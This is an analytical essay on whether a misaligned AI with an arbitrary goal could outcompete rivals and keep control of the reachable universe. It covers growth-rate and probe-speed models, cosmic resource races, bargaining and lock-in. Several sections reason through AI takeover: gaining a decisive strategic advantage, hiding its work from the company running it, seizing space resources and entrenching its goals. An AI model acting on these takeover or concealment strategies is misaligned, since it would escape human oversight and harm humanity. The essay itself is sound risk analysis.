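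He accepts that his reply would fail if there were objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent AI could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, because philosophers dispute all three parts. Even if it did hold, it might not save people. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

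Häggström also describes a way for a rival to change a paperclip maximizer's goal. A stronger AI captures it and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. Agreeing produces more paperclips, so the paperclip maximizer rewrites its own goal. (On one controversial theory of rational choice, it would refuse, so that nobody gained by making such threats.)

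A captor could make a similar offer to almost any AI, so this weakness isn't specific to pointless goals. If an AI valued intelligence, the captor could promise to build and run a brilliant mind, and threaten to destroy every computer it found if the AI refused.

Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects. If orthogonality holds in its strongest form, the point can settle almost anywhere. It can settle only on the one correct morality if the Tall Order is true, and only on intelligence if Land is right. The point could also have an intermediate number of resting places, each attracting the goals near it.

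The intermediate view seems the most plausible. Jessica Taylor, a writer lumpenspace cites, argues that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, so some of an AI's values change as it learns. An AI might therefore come to want some other molecular shape instead of paperclips. This would refute the claim that it keeps its original goal, but the reachable universe would be just as worthless to people.

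### How large is the cost?

The selection argument works only if a paperclip maximizer has a disadvantage that its rivals avoid, and nobody has measured one. Storing and translating the goal would probably take almost no resources. Checking upgrades to make sure they preserve the goal might be a serious disadvantage, but only while a rival was close behind.

lumpenspace lists several observations that would count against the selection argument. Increasingly capable models might keep their exact training targets while their picture of the world changed completely. Systems that modify themselves might protect whatever goals they inherited. Agents that aimed at intelligence might regularly lose, in complex environments, to agents with narrow and rigid goals. One commenter agreed with the general view but had trouble turning it into anything specific enough to bet on.

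Researchers could test whether a pointless goal makes an AI less competitive by training copies of one model with equal computing power in a long simulated economy. They would reward some copies for the resources they hold at the end and others for making an arbitrary product, and change the rules several times along the way. If translating the arbitrary goal into useful actions takes a lot of computation, the product-makers should fall further behind after each change. If they learn to gather resources first and make the product last, the gap should shrink as the models become more capable.

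A small disadvantage would be hard to detect. If the arbitrary goal reduced an AI's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 49.5%, researchers would need about 40,000 contests to tell the difference from luck.

A second experiment could measure how much capability a model gives up when it refuses Land's pill to protect its goal. Researchers could offer the model a choice of upgrades for its successor, some of which would make the successor more capable but less likely to pursue the model's current goal. The model's choices might reflect what its developers had trained it to say about changing its goals, so researchers would need to repeat the test on models with different training. They would also need to give the models real control over the upgrade, since a model that suspected a test might choose differently.

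## How large an advantage does it take to displace a rival?

A pointless goal might make an AI slightly slower at improving itself, and a gap in its skills might make it slightly worse at mining. Whether such a small disadvantage decides who gets the reachable universe depends on how long the two sides compete and whether it compounds. While two AIs share a solar system, each uses its factories to build more factories, so a difference in growth rate compounds. Once both have launched probes, neither can go faster than light, and the faster side's lead grows much more slowly.

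### Growing in the same solar system

Suppose two AIs, A and B, start with industries of size A₀ and B₀ that grow at constant rates gA and gB. After a time t, the ratio between them is

A/B = (A₀/B₀) × e^((gA − gB)t)

A larger start multiplies A's lead once. A higher growth rate goes on multiplying it for as long as both keep growing.

A million-ton factory needs about 48 doublings to reach the mass of Mercury. If B grows 5% more slowly than A, it completes only 45.6 doublings in the same time, which leaves it 2.4 doublings behind, at about a fifth of A's size. B could make up the difference by starting about 2.5 doubling times before A. That is about eleven weeks if A doubles every month, but more than 1,200 years if A doubles every 500 years, like Freitas's probe.

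The table shows how quickly this changes with the size of the disadvantage, for two AIs that start with equal industries.

| B's growth rate compared with A's | B's size after A has doubled 48 times | Head start B needs to draw level (in A's doubling times) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% slower | 72% of A's | 0.5 |
| 5% slower | 19% | 2.5 |
| 10% slower | 3.6% | 5.3 |
| 20% slower | 0.13% | 12 |
| 50% slower | 0.000006% | 48 |

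So a lead of a few months would protect an AI with a mild weakness, but an AI that grew half as fast as its rival would need a lead of four years.

An AI that had already taken over the Earth might also start with far more industry than its rival. If its industry were a thousand times larger but grew 5% more slowly, the rival would need about 200 doublings to catch up. The rival would run out of material in the solar system long before then, because the planets contain only enough for about 61 doublings of the million-ton factory, and even the Sun's mass would allow only about 71.

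Growth would probably slow before then, as machines filled the surface of each planet. Each AI could then dig only the part it held, and the ratio between them would stop changing. This would favor whichever AI was ahead at the time.

A discovery could matter more than any steady difference in growth rate. Suppose both AIs double every month, and after two years B works out how to double twice a month. Two years later, B would be 24 doublings ahead if Earth's resources lasted that long. Such discoveries give a more general system its best chance, since it is more likely to make them. But A could cancel the advantage by copying B's method, and an AI with a large lead might attack before its rival discovered anything.

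### Overtaking between the stars

Now suppose that B launches first at speed vB, and A launches a time D later at a higher speed vA. B reaches a place at distance L after a time L/vB, and A reaches it after D + L/vA. The two arrive together where

L = D × vA × vB / (vA − vB)

If A travels at 99.5% of the speed of light, B travels at 99%, and A starts a year late, A overtakes B at about 197 light-years and arrives first everywhere beyond that. A sphere of that radius contains roughly a hundred thousand stars, a tiny fraction of a single galaxy.

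In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) uses the same comparison to decide when to launch a probe. For a target a billion light-years away, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probe faster by about one billionth of the speed of light.

| Speed of B (light = 100%) | Speed of A | Overtaking distance if B starts a year earlier | If B starts a million years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.3 light-years | 1.3 million light-years |
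| 50% | 52% | 13 light-years | 13 million light-years |
| 99% | 99.5% | 197 light-years | 197 million light-years |
| 99% | 99.01% | 9,800 light-years | 9.8 billion light-years |

The formula also works in an expanding universe if the fronts keep a steady speed relative to nearby galaxies, the delay is short compared with the age of the universe, and we measure distances as they are today. If B expands at 99% of the speed of light and its rival at 99.5%, B would need a head start of about 80 million years to stay ahead all the way to the edge of what it could ever reach. Two AIs built on Earth would be at most a few years apart, so a very small difference in speed could decide which one gets nearly everything. An alien civilization could easily have a head start of 80 million years.

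Olson includes a similar contest in his 2015 model. One kind of civilization expands at 50% of the speed of light and takes 10 million years to put newly reached matter to use. Another expands at 52% but takes 100 million years. The 90-million-year difference acts as a head start for the slower kind, and by the formula the faster kind overtakes it at about 1.2 billion light-years. In Olson's simulation, the slower kind fills more of the universe at first and the faster kind overtakes it later. But among civilizations that appear late, the slower kind does better, because they run into their neighbors before the extra speed has made up for the longer delay.

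All of this assumes that A's probes can pass freely through space that B holds. Olson makes a similar assumption in his 2015 model, where overlapping fronts keep growing and each claims whatever space is still empty. But he doesn't let a new civilization start inside occupied territory and break out. If B could block A's probes, the first AI to surround the solar system would win, however slow it was. Free passage is more plausible if A launches directly at distant galaxies, because its probes can coast through nearly empty space without stopping. Probes that refuel at every star would have to land where B was already established.

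Even with free passage, A gains only the places B has not reached. It would have to use force to displace B from the first 197 light-years.

### Would a speed difference last?

The overtaking formula also assumes that A stays faster, which there is good reason to doubt. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) argues that ambitious civilizations will all face about the same practical speed limit. Hanson and colleagues also expect a universal expansion speed, because space is much the same everywhere and competition pushes everyone to go faster.

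Sandberg estimates some possible limits on a probe's speed. At 87% of the speed of light, the thin gas between the stars delivers about 46 kilowatts to each square meter of a probe's front, more than 30 times the power of sunlight above the atmosphere. A cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A one-meter rod with a front of one square centimeter could travel at up to about 99.995% before getting that hot.

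A better shape therefore increases speed by about 0.3%. Over about 300 light-years, that would be enough to overtake a rival with a year's head start. But the rival could discover the same shape, and once both had it, more intelligence would not make either faster.

More energy would help less and less as the probes approached the speed of light. Going from 99% to 99.5% of light speed takes about half as much energy again for each kilogram. The faster probe also needs about 40% more mass at launch to be able to stop, even with a perfect rocket, so the total energy roughly doubles. Sandberg concludes that if two groups have the same technology, the one with more resources can send faster probes to every target and win.

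A group with more resources can still lose through poor planning. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources spends everything on reaching a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group would need 361 years to get there directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first collects resources from nearby stars and uses them to launch much faster probes. To win, it must collect for at least 7 years but no more than 40.

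An AI with broad skills and poor judgment could make better probes than its rival and have four times the resources, yet lose by launching at the wrong time.

An AI can also speed up its front by spending less time at each stop. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives the speed of a front that moves from one evenly spaced star to the next as

v = d / (d/vp + T)

where d is the distance between stops, vp is the speed of the probes and T is the time each stop takes. Suppose that the stops are 10 light-years apart and the probes travel at 99% of the speed of light. If each stop takes 31 years, the front advances at only 24% of the speed of light and needs about 410,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If each stop takes one year, it advances at 90% and needs about 110,000 years.

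Faster factories make much less difference between galaxies. With a stop every three million light-years, a front makes about 330 stops over a billion light-years. Cutting 30 years from each stop would save only about 10,000 years on a journey that takes a billion years. A system with faster factories could therefore win a race for the Milky Way but would gain little in a race for distant galaxies, unless its rival was less than 10,000 years ahead.

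### Rivals that start far apart

A small advantage in speed matters most between neighbors. Suppose two fronts start at the same time, a distance d apart, and one is 1% faster. If the faster one can pass freely, the slower one is confined to a sphere of radius about 50d. For neighboring stars four light-years apart, the slower front keeps a sphere only 200 light-years in radius. For civilizations a billion light-years apart, the radius would be 50 billion light-years, much farther than either could ever reach, so the faster one would gain very little.

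When rivals expand at the same speed, the outcome depends on which started first. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) considers a young civilization that sees another begin to expand and immediately launches its own probes. By the time the light from the start of that expansion arrives, the older civilization has been expanding for a very long time.

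If the two are three billion light-years apart and both expand at 30% of the speed of light, Olson's formulas give the newcomer 55% of the volume it would have filled alone. It gets 27% at 60% of the speed of light, 6% at 90%, and 0.6% at 99%. Higher speeds help the older civilization more because its front follows closely behind the light that reveals it. The newcomer fills the largest total volume if nobody can expand faster than about three-quarters of the speed of light.

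Two visible rivals could trap the newcomer. If they appear 90 degrees apart in the sky, each three billion light-years away, and everyone expands at more than about 76% of the speed of light, the newcomer reaches a border in every direction.

Once everyone had reached the same speed limit, better engineering wouldn't much help a civilization that started late to displace one that started early. This would hinder an AI from Earth if it started late, and help protect it from more capable latecomers if it started early.

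### Burning the cosmic commons

Even with identical technology, one side might travel faster because it was willing to devote more resources to speed. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson, the economist behind the grabby aliens model, worked out how this could affect a population of colonists.

In Hanson's model, small spacecraft called seeds travel to "oases", which are stars or other places with useful resources. A seed that lands builds a colony, which grows until it launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists have different values, are free to act on them, and pass many of them on to their descendants.

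The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × M)

where R is the amount of resources it has when it launches, C is the cost of each seed, and M is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive. Staying longer increases R but delays the next generation. Faster or tougher seeds cost more, and on longer flights more of them fail.

Suppose a colony can launch a thousand seeds and one in a hundred survives, so it founds ten new colonies. It could have launched fewer seeds earlier, or aimed them farther away, and still founded at least one. A line of colonists that does this moves ahead of the others and gets first choice of the next oases. The others then have to do the same or fall behind. The pressure to go faster ends only when colonies have no extra surviving seeds to give up for speed, which happens when an average of one seed from each colony survives.

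Selection therefore favors colonists at the front who spend all their resources on expanding further. A colony that sets aside a tenth of its resources for paperclips, art or comfort launches fewer or slower seeds than its neighbors, and after enough generations its descendants are no longer at the front. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

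However, if the risk of losing a seed is the same for every light-year, the fastest colonists do best by waiting to send seeds until growth at their oasis begins to slow. They would also put far more resources into tougher seeds. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per light-year raises this to one in a million, so a tougher seed is worth making even if it takes up to a million times the resources.

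The winner of this race does not get everything, because the leading colonists have no use for resources that can't support fast growth. A slower second wave could collect them. Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same place would cover less than half the volume of the first if it moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed (0.79³ is about 0.49). A patient AI that was poor at racing might survive on what faster ones left behind.

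Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that leading colonists could leave a few members at each oasis while losing very little speed. These members could settle the oasis properly and spread to empty ones nearby. Since selection works only weakly against leaving members behind, the long-term owners of a region might have almost any goal, as long as their ancestors kept up with the front. For example, a paperclip maximizer could travel as fast as any other colonist and still leave a small factory at every star.

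### How well does Hanson's model fit?

Hanson's result depends on having many generations. Suppose colonists who put all their resources into speed start as one in a million and gain 1% on everyone else each generation. They need about 1,400 generations to become as numerous as the rest. A front that crosses the Milky Way in steps of 10 light-years goes through 10,000 generations, which is more than enough. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches involve only two or three generations, so the fastest colonists would remain about one in a million.

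In the 2008 version of his model, Hanson rules out direct launches by assuming that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage. If that assumption is wrong, what happens at the edge of the universe depends much more on who launched first and what they wanted. People often cite the model as a forecast, but Hanson's own claim is modest. He gives his whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of describing at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

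It is also unclear how much the racers would burn. Sandberg calculates how large a region a civilization would have to harvest to launch its probes at extreme speeds. A single solar system can power probes at 87% of the speed of light. For probes with a hundred million times the energy of their own mass, the region's radius would be only about 460 times as large as for those slower probes. Even that larger region is tiny compared with the space the probes can reach.

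Serious waste might begin once every side had reached the speed limit. Each could then improve its chances only by sending more probes, and additional probes would always help. Sandberg adds that resources may be far more valuable in the distant future, when a colder universe allows more computation for the same energy. Using them too early could reduce the computation they provide by a factor of 10^30.

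While Hanson was working on the model, Wei Dai suggested to him on a mailing list that regions might compete only at their borders and leave their interiors almost untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (March 1998), Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but accepted that someone would have to build a model to find out. Dai's suggestion has some force in a finite universe, because a region that has filled all the space it can reach has nowhere left to race to.

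### Carlsmith's locusts

A paperclip maximizer can copy most of what a power-seeking rival does, as the strategy-stealing assumption suggests. But it might not want to copy the "locusts" Carlsmith describes, which value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. When they reach a new galaxy, they might burn nearly all of it to arrive at the next one 1% faster.

A paperclip maximizer would be reluctant to burn the galaxy for speed, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people would be reluctant too. The locusts lose nothing they value by burning it. If burning it does make them faster, they can beat both of the other AIs, and it makes no difference that one has a worthless goal and the other a good one.

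A 1% gain in speed would matter. A probe travelling at 90% of the speed of light would reach a galaxy three million light-years away about 33,000 years earlier if it went 1% faster. But the same gain is harder to achieve at higher speeds. A probe at 99% would have to reach 99.99%, which takes about 11 times as much energy per kilogram and, with a perfect rocket, 10 times as much mass to stop. A probe at 99.5% could not go 1% faster, because it would exceed the speed of light. If dust and heat limit everyone to the same speed, the locusts gain very little from being willing to burn galaxies.

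Merely carrying instructions for a goal other than growth would hardly slow a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than four days late after ten billion light-years. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* discusses a similar argument by Carl Shulman, that agents with many different values would all have reason to expand first. The essay calls this argument thought-provoking but far from conclusive. It describes selection for expansion as almost trivially real, but the strength of that selection as uncertain.

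Carlsmith lists other ways a rival could gain an advantage, such as being willing to lie and steal. Good agents would find this harder to copy than a paperclip maximizer would. Locusts differ because their advantage works against almost anyone who wants to save some resources for later.

It is less clear that anyone would create locusts. Carlsmith admits that he chose them out of all possible value systems because they fit the argument, and that real competition might never produce them. When a listener pointed out that the first ones would probably be only partly locust-like, he replied that competition would still push toward locusts. But full locusts would require either many rounds of selection or an AI that already had such values when it took over.

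### Bargaining instead of racing

Carlsmith distinguishes races that everyone would like to stop from conflicts with a rival who doesn't want to stop. Two paperclip maximizers that burn galaxies to outrun each other are in the first situation, as are two countries in an arms race. Each side would prefer that both slow down, so the problem is to make an agreement and keep it.

Suppose two AIs each have an even chance of winning a race for a set of galaxies, and racing would use up a fifth of the resources. Each would get 40% of the total on average if they raced, but 50% if they divided the galaxies equally and stayed on their own side. Even a 45% share would be better than racing. A weaker AI could therefore keep part of the reachable universe without being able to win, as long as the stronger AI would lose some resources by beating it.

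Locusts would not agree to burn less, since burning is what they want, but they might agree to divide territory. In the same example, a locust can expect 50% from the race, because it does not count the fifth that burns as a loss. It would accept any share above 50%, and its opponent would accept any share above 40%, so both would gain if the locust received 55% and its opponent 45%. If burning improved the locust's chances of winning, it would demand more. If it valued growing quickly rather than the total it consumed, it might not accept any border.

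An agreement also has to hold after the probes leave. Sandberg warns that coordination can't be enforced over large distances, so the parties would have to settle the rules while still in contact. In an earlier message to Dai, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead of an agreed limit rise roughly exponentially with how far ahead they are.

Hanson's 2008 chapter explains that a home system can catch rebels who break away only while it is still growing and inventing. If rebels leave at half the speed of light, and a century later their home launches probes at 80% of the speed of light, the probes overtake them about 130 light-years from home. Once technology stops improving, the rebels travel as fast as anyone who follows them, so nobody at home can stop them.

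Two AIs in the same solar system could avoid the problem by building their probes together. Each probe would carry instructions to divide whatever it found, and neither AI would have a separate fleet that could break the agreement. Each AI would need to be able to check the shared design for hidden instructions and confirm that the other was not secretly building its own probes. A weaker or less careful AI might miss something, so an AI with poor judgment could come out of the negotiations with less than it could have held in a race.

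### Would locusts have to be intelligent?

Carlsmith thinks mindless locusts are possible. A listener at his talk suggested that a superintelligence could travel from galaxy to galaxy and release a simple self-copying blight in each one. Carlsmith accepted that such a simple system might withstand slightly different competitors, even if something very different could beat it.

Hanson's 2008 chapter describes two ways for colonists to arrive at the fastest strategy. They might have fixed habits, such as launching a certain number of years after landing, and selection would keep the habits that worked. This needs no intelligence, but it takes many generations, and the habits might fail when conditions change. Alternatively, colonists who wanted to win at any cost could calculate the best strategy in advance. One or two such groups could set the pace for everyone.

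Direct launches to distant galaxies leave almost no time for selection to find the right speed, probe design and launch date, so the first locusts would have to be intelligent enough to choose these themselves, or come from something that was. After that, most of the copying could be simple.

Carlsmith worries most about superintelligent locusts. An opponent might make up for the resources it refused to burn by outthinking a mindless blight. Against equally intelligent locusts, it would need another advantage, such as an earlier start or more energy.

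## Could the first AI to win keep later and better rivals out?

The comparisons of growth rates and probe speeds assume that every competitor keeps competing. But an AI that wins once may be able to end the competition by taking every factory, computer and launch site that a rival would need. The more general system that the objection relies on might then never exist, and a flaw that would have ruined the AI in a long competition might do it little harm.

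To win in this way, the AI would need a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead big enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The AI would have to be far enough ahead in something its rivals couldn't counter in time, such as weapons, hacking or industrial output, but it wouldn't have to be better than them at everything.

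### How a lead becomes decisive

A two-month lead could be decisive or make little difference, depending on how fast AI is improving at the time. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the gap between projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a week, a project that is two months ahead finishes before its nearest rival begins. If it lasts ten years, the rival reaches each stage two months after the leader, who has little time to use each advantage.

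Economic growth could widen a lead even if both sides grow by the same rule. Forethought, a research organization, considers an economy in which machines do all the work, so that it can turn its output directly into more workers. The bigger such an economy is, the faster it grows:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output, Y(t) is the output after time t, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose the leader starts 10% larger than the follower. When the follower has doubled, the leader is 22% larger. When the follower has grown fivefold, the leader is 83% larger, and when it has grown tenfold, the leader is 11 times its size. The follower stays the same amount of time behind, but the leader grows by a larger and larger factor in that time. The formula soon gives infinite output, so real growth would have to slow at some point.

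In this model, trading partners count as one economy, so a country would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow the others if they traded with one another. A country with a quarter couldn't do it, because the others together would be three times its size. A misaligned AI on one company's computers would start with far less than half, although Forethought finds it "strikingly plausible" that even a single company could outgrow the world.

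The leader also has to keep its discoveries to itself. Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly by adopting others' technology. Forethought gives a more recent example, OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The announcement included a graph of how results improved with more computing time, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. To prevent such copying, a country would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad. A misaligned AI might find secrecy easier, since it would have no reason to publish or sell anything, but it would also have to hide its work from the company that runs it.

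A LessWrong reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying would be too slow to matter, because people leak and spy at human speed. If the leader advances at 100 times the normal rate, a secret that takes a year to leak is out of date by a century of normal progress. This is convincing if the follower depends on human spies, but a follower with its own AI could steal and copy much faster.

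In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Across thousands of combinations of assumptions, the results fall into two main groups. Either the follower catches up through copying and investment, or a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. The lead can grow this way without self-improving AI, if wide use supplies data for better models and the profits pay for more hardware. But the model assumes that AI systems do what their owners want, so it applies to a rogue AI only by analogy.

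### Leads between developers in 2026

Leads among public models are short. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. In September, Epoch estimated that the record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead represented roughly four months of progress. But on November 17, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The best models that anyone can download, which are Chinese, are some months behind.

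The companies keep their strongest models to themselves, so the leader could be further ahead than these rankings show. Their published results suggest that the internal models are close too. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that in October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company might hold a result back until a rival is about to publish.

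Progress may also be speeding up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how well its base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. METR calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If the models' abilities were also improving seven times faster, a four-month lead would now be worth 28 months of progress at the earlier rate. But ability may not follow prediction error so closely, and the figures cover only OpenAI, whose rivals may have sped up as well.

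No developer appears to have a decisive lead in late 2026. If a takeoff began from this position and lasted a year or more, several AIs of similar strength would probably go through it at the same time. If it lasted a few weeks, even a lead of a month or two might be decisive.

### Claiming the solar system

An AI could also turn a short lead into a lasting one by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that whoever collected the rest could outgrow everyone else without fighting.

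*3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates how quickly a pioneer in space would price out latecomers. In its scenario, a company or country launches solar collectors and uses their power to mine asteroids for material to build more. After four years, the collectors cover about 80 times their original area. If the pioneer spent $500 million at the start, a rival who noticed only after those four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and might be unable to build and launch that much equipment at all. The pioneer could also place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the rival's.

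A commenter made a more general version of this argument in reply to *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment*, a 2023 forum post. The post claims that even if developers learned to build a safe superintelligence, governments would still have to stop careless or hostile groups from building a dangerous one. The commenter argued that a safe AI able to do research and run industry could first bring its technology to the frontier and take the unclaimed resources of space. Any later AI would then have far too few resources to compete, even if its technology was just as good. The first AI could stop engineered diseases with physical barriers, detectors and sterilization. It would also have enough resources to find every software flaw that an attacker with few resources might find, and to build millions of interceptors for each attempted missile strike.

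The commenter meant this as reassurance about safe AI, but a paperclip maximizer with the same industrial capacity would be just as hard to displace, because the argument doesn't depend on the incumbent being friendly.

It would also be hard to displace with better technology. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Even if a newcomer running on a one-gigawatt power station did a million times more with each watt, an incumbent using all of the Sun's output would outmatch it by nearly 400 billion to one. The newcomer would need a method that doesn't depend on having more resources, such as breaking into the incumbent's machines and turning them against it. An incumbent with a serious gap in its abilities could lose this way, for instance if it was superb at mining but poor at computer security.

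An incumbent that stayed on Earth would be in a weaker position. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that a defender has to control enough resources to beat any weapon that others could build from the rest. For example, an AI that escaped into space might aim a large asteroid at Earth, or build a laser with a beam wider than the planet. The essay argues that a defender also has to discover enough science to withstand any weapon that others could develop from what it hasn't discovered. An AI that took over Earth and then stopped exploring because its goal seemed secure would meet neither requirement.

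### Preserving a goal for billions of years

To keep control permanently, an AI would have to keep rivals out and also avoid slowly turning into something else. Researchers call this permanent control lock-in, and they did not always have a detailed case for it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky described his own earlier treatment of the subject as "pretty hand-wavy".

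The most detailed case is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let an institution pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

The institution would store its goal as a working mind as well as a text. It could then start up an old AI and ask it about a technology that the AI had never seen, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible. To protect the mind from damage, the institution would keep many copies and correct each one by majority vote. Suppose that each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong at each check, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven, it is wrong less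 than once in a billion checks. If the copies were kept in many places, some would also survive an earthquake or a fire.

An AI can change as it learns, even if the original is stored perfectly. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original, give each the facts in a different order, and compare their answers. It could return its workers to an earlier state whenever their tasks allowed, and have less experienced copies check the ones that had to keep learning. If a line of thought kept changing the copies' goals, the institution could forbid it. As a last resort, it could stop all scientific and social change, although a civilization that did this too early might never leave Earth.

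Natural disasters would pose little danger. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops, but machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They are more confident that the chance is at least 20%.

They say they don't consider whether a misaligned AI could build such an institution after a takeover. The AI would have to solve its own alignment problem, since its workers would have to share its goal. Unlike people, it could start with exact copies of itself, but every improved version would raise the problem again.

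Their institution would also have trouble supervising a much cleverer AI, because it couldn't easily tell what the AI was planning. It might have to stay at the frontier of AI or ban anything better. An AI with a permanent weakness could therefore stay in power only by stopping anyone from building one without that weakness.

Keeping rivals out could require a great deal of surveillance if people were still alive. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, running one AI guard on such hardware for each of eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, around six times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6% of output. An AI that had killed everyone would only have to watch its own machines.

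Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that a regime could make itself permanent in stages. A government secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for 40. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Thirty such periods, each twice as long as the last, would add up to more than ten billion years. If the regime had a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it would have a 4% chance of lasting that long. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the chance would be 81%. The argument therefore depends on the regime getting better at holding power faster than new threats appear.

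### Does permanent control demand too much?

lumpenspace regards lock-in as the best reply to the selection argument, but doubts that a singleton could ever relax. It would have to look out for new threats, repair itself, manage the solar system and police its own descendants, and some of the dangers would be ones it couldn't fully predict. All of this takes a great deal of intelligence, so an AI that had eaten its rivals would still be under pressure to become more intelligent.

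This argument is good against an AI with narrow skills but much weaker against a generally capable paperclip maximizer, which could do all of this work for the sake of future paperclips. The work would also need only a small share of its energy. Just 1% of the Sun's output, used for research and defense, would be about 20 million times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the political magazine Palladium, makes the stronger claim that no ruler of this kind can last. It argues that any ruler has to describe the world and its own values in simple terms, and that the ruler's success changes the world until those terms no longer fit. For example, it says "liberty" had a clear meaning in eighteenth-century America but has since become ambiguous. A large system also needs specialized parts, such as an army, industries and intelligence agencies,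 and each part develops its own interests. These parts cooperate mainly when an outsider threatens them all, so under a ruler with no enemies they lose their main reason to cooperate.

The Palladium essay adds that mathematics may prevent an AI from ensuring that its copies and successors stay unified. MIRI spent years looking for designs that would let an AI prove that they would cooperate and keep its goal, but ran into results like Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system that is rich enough can't prove everything that is true about itself. The essay concludes that stable unity is probably impossible.

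That conclusion is too strong. A copy may be loyal even if the AI can't prove it, and tests could make the AI confident of its copies without proof. Most of the essay's other evidence comes from human states, whose leaders age and whose soldiers can refuse orders. Still, the decay from within that the essay describes is the most likely way for a victor to lose power, since it doesn't require an outside rival to survive.

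### Attack and defense in space

Even an AI that never achieved complete control might keep its territory if taking it would require too many resources. One reader, commenting on Carlsmith's talk about competition, put the chance that space war mostly favors defenders at perhaps 80%. The reader concluded that leaving locust-like systems unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%, because in most cases others could hold on to what they had. Carlsmith was less sure, saying that people often tell him confidently that defense will win, but that he doesn't consider himself an expert on the physics.

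*3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives reasons for the optimistic view. Its example is two stars, each surrounded by a swarm of solar collectors, and its guess is that a defender could hold off the other side's entire output with a fifth of its own, or perhaps a twentieth. A cloud of debris around the defender's system would absorb the first beams or missiles and give warning of the rest. The defender could make repairs with nearby material, while the attacker would have to send everything across light-years. An attacker 100 light-years away would also see its target as it was a century earlier, and after its weapons arrived, it would wait another century to find out whether they had worked. To keep the system, it would then have to send ships and defeat any that the defender had hidden outside.

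These ratios compare one star with another. If an attacker could direct the output of a thousand stars at one, a defender with a twentyfold advantage would still lose unless its neighbors helped. The defender's equipment is also fragile. A commenter on *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* noted that tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite and a cheap projectile might wreck a giant space laser. A swarm of many separate collectors would be harder to destroy, though each collector would still be thin.

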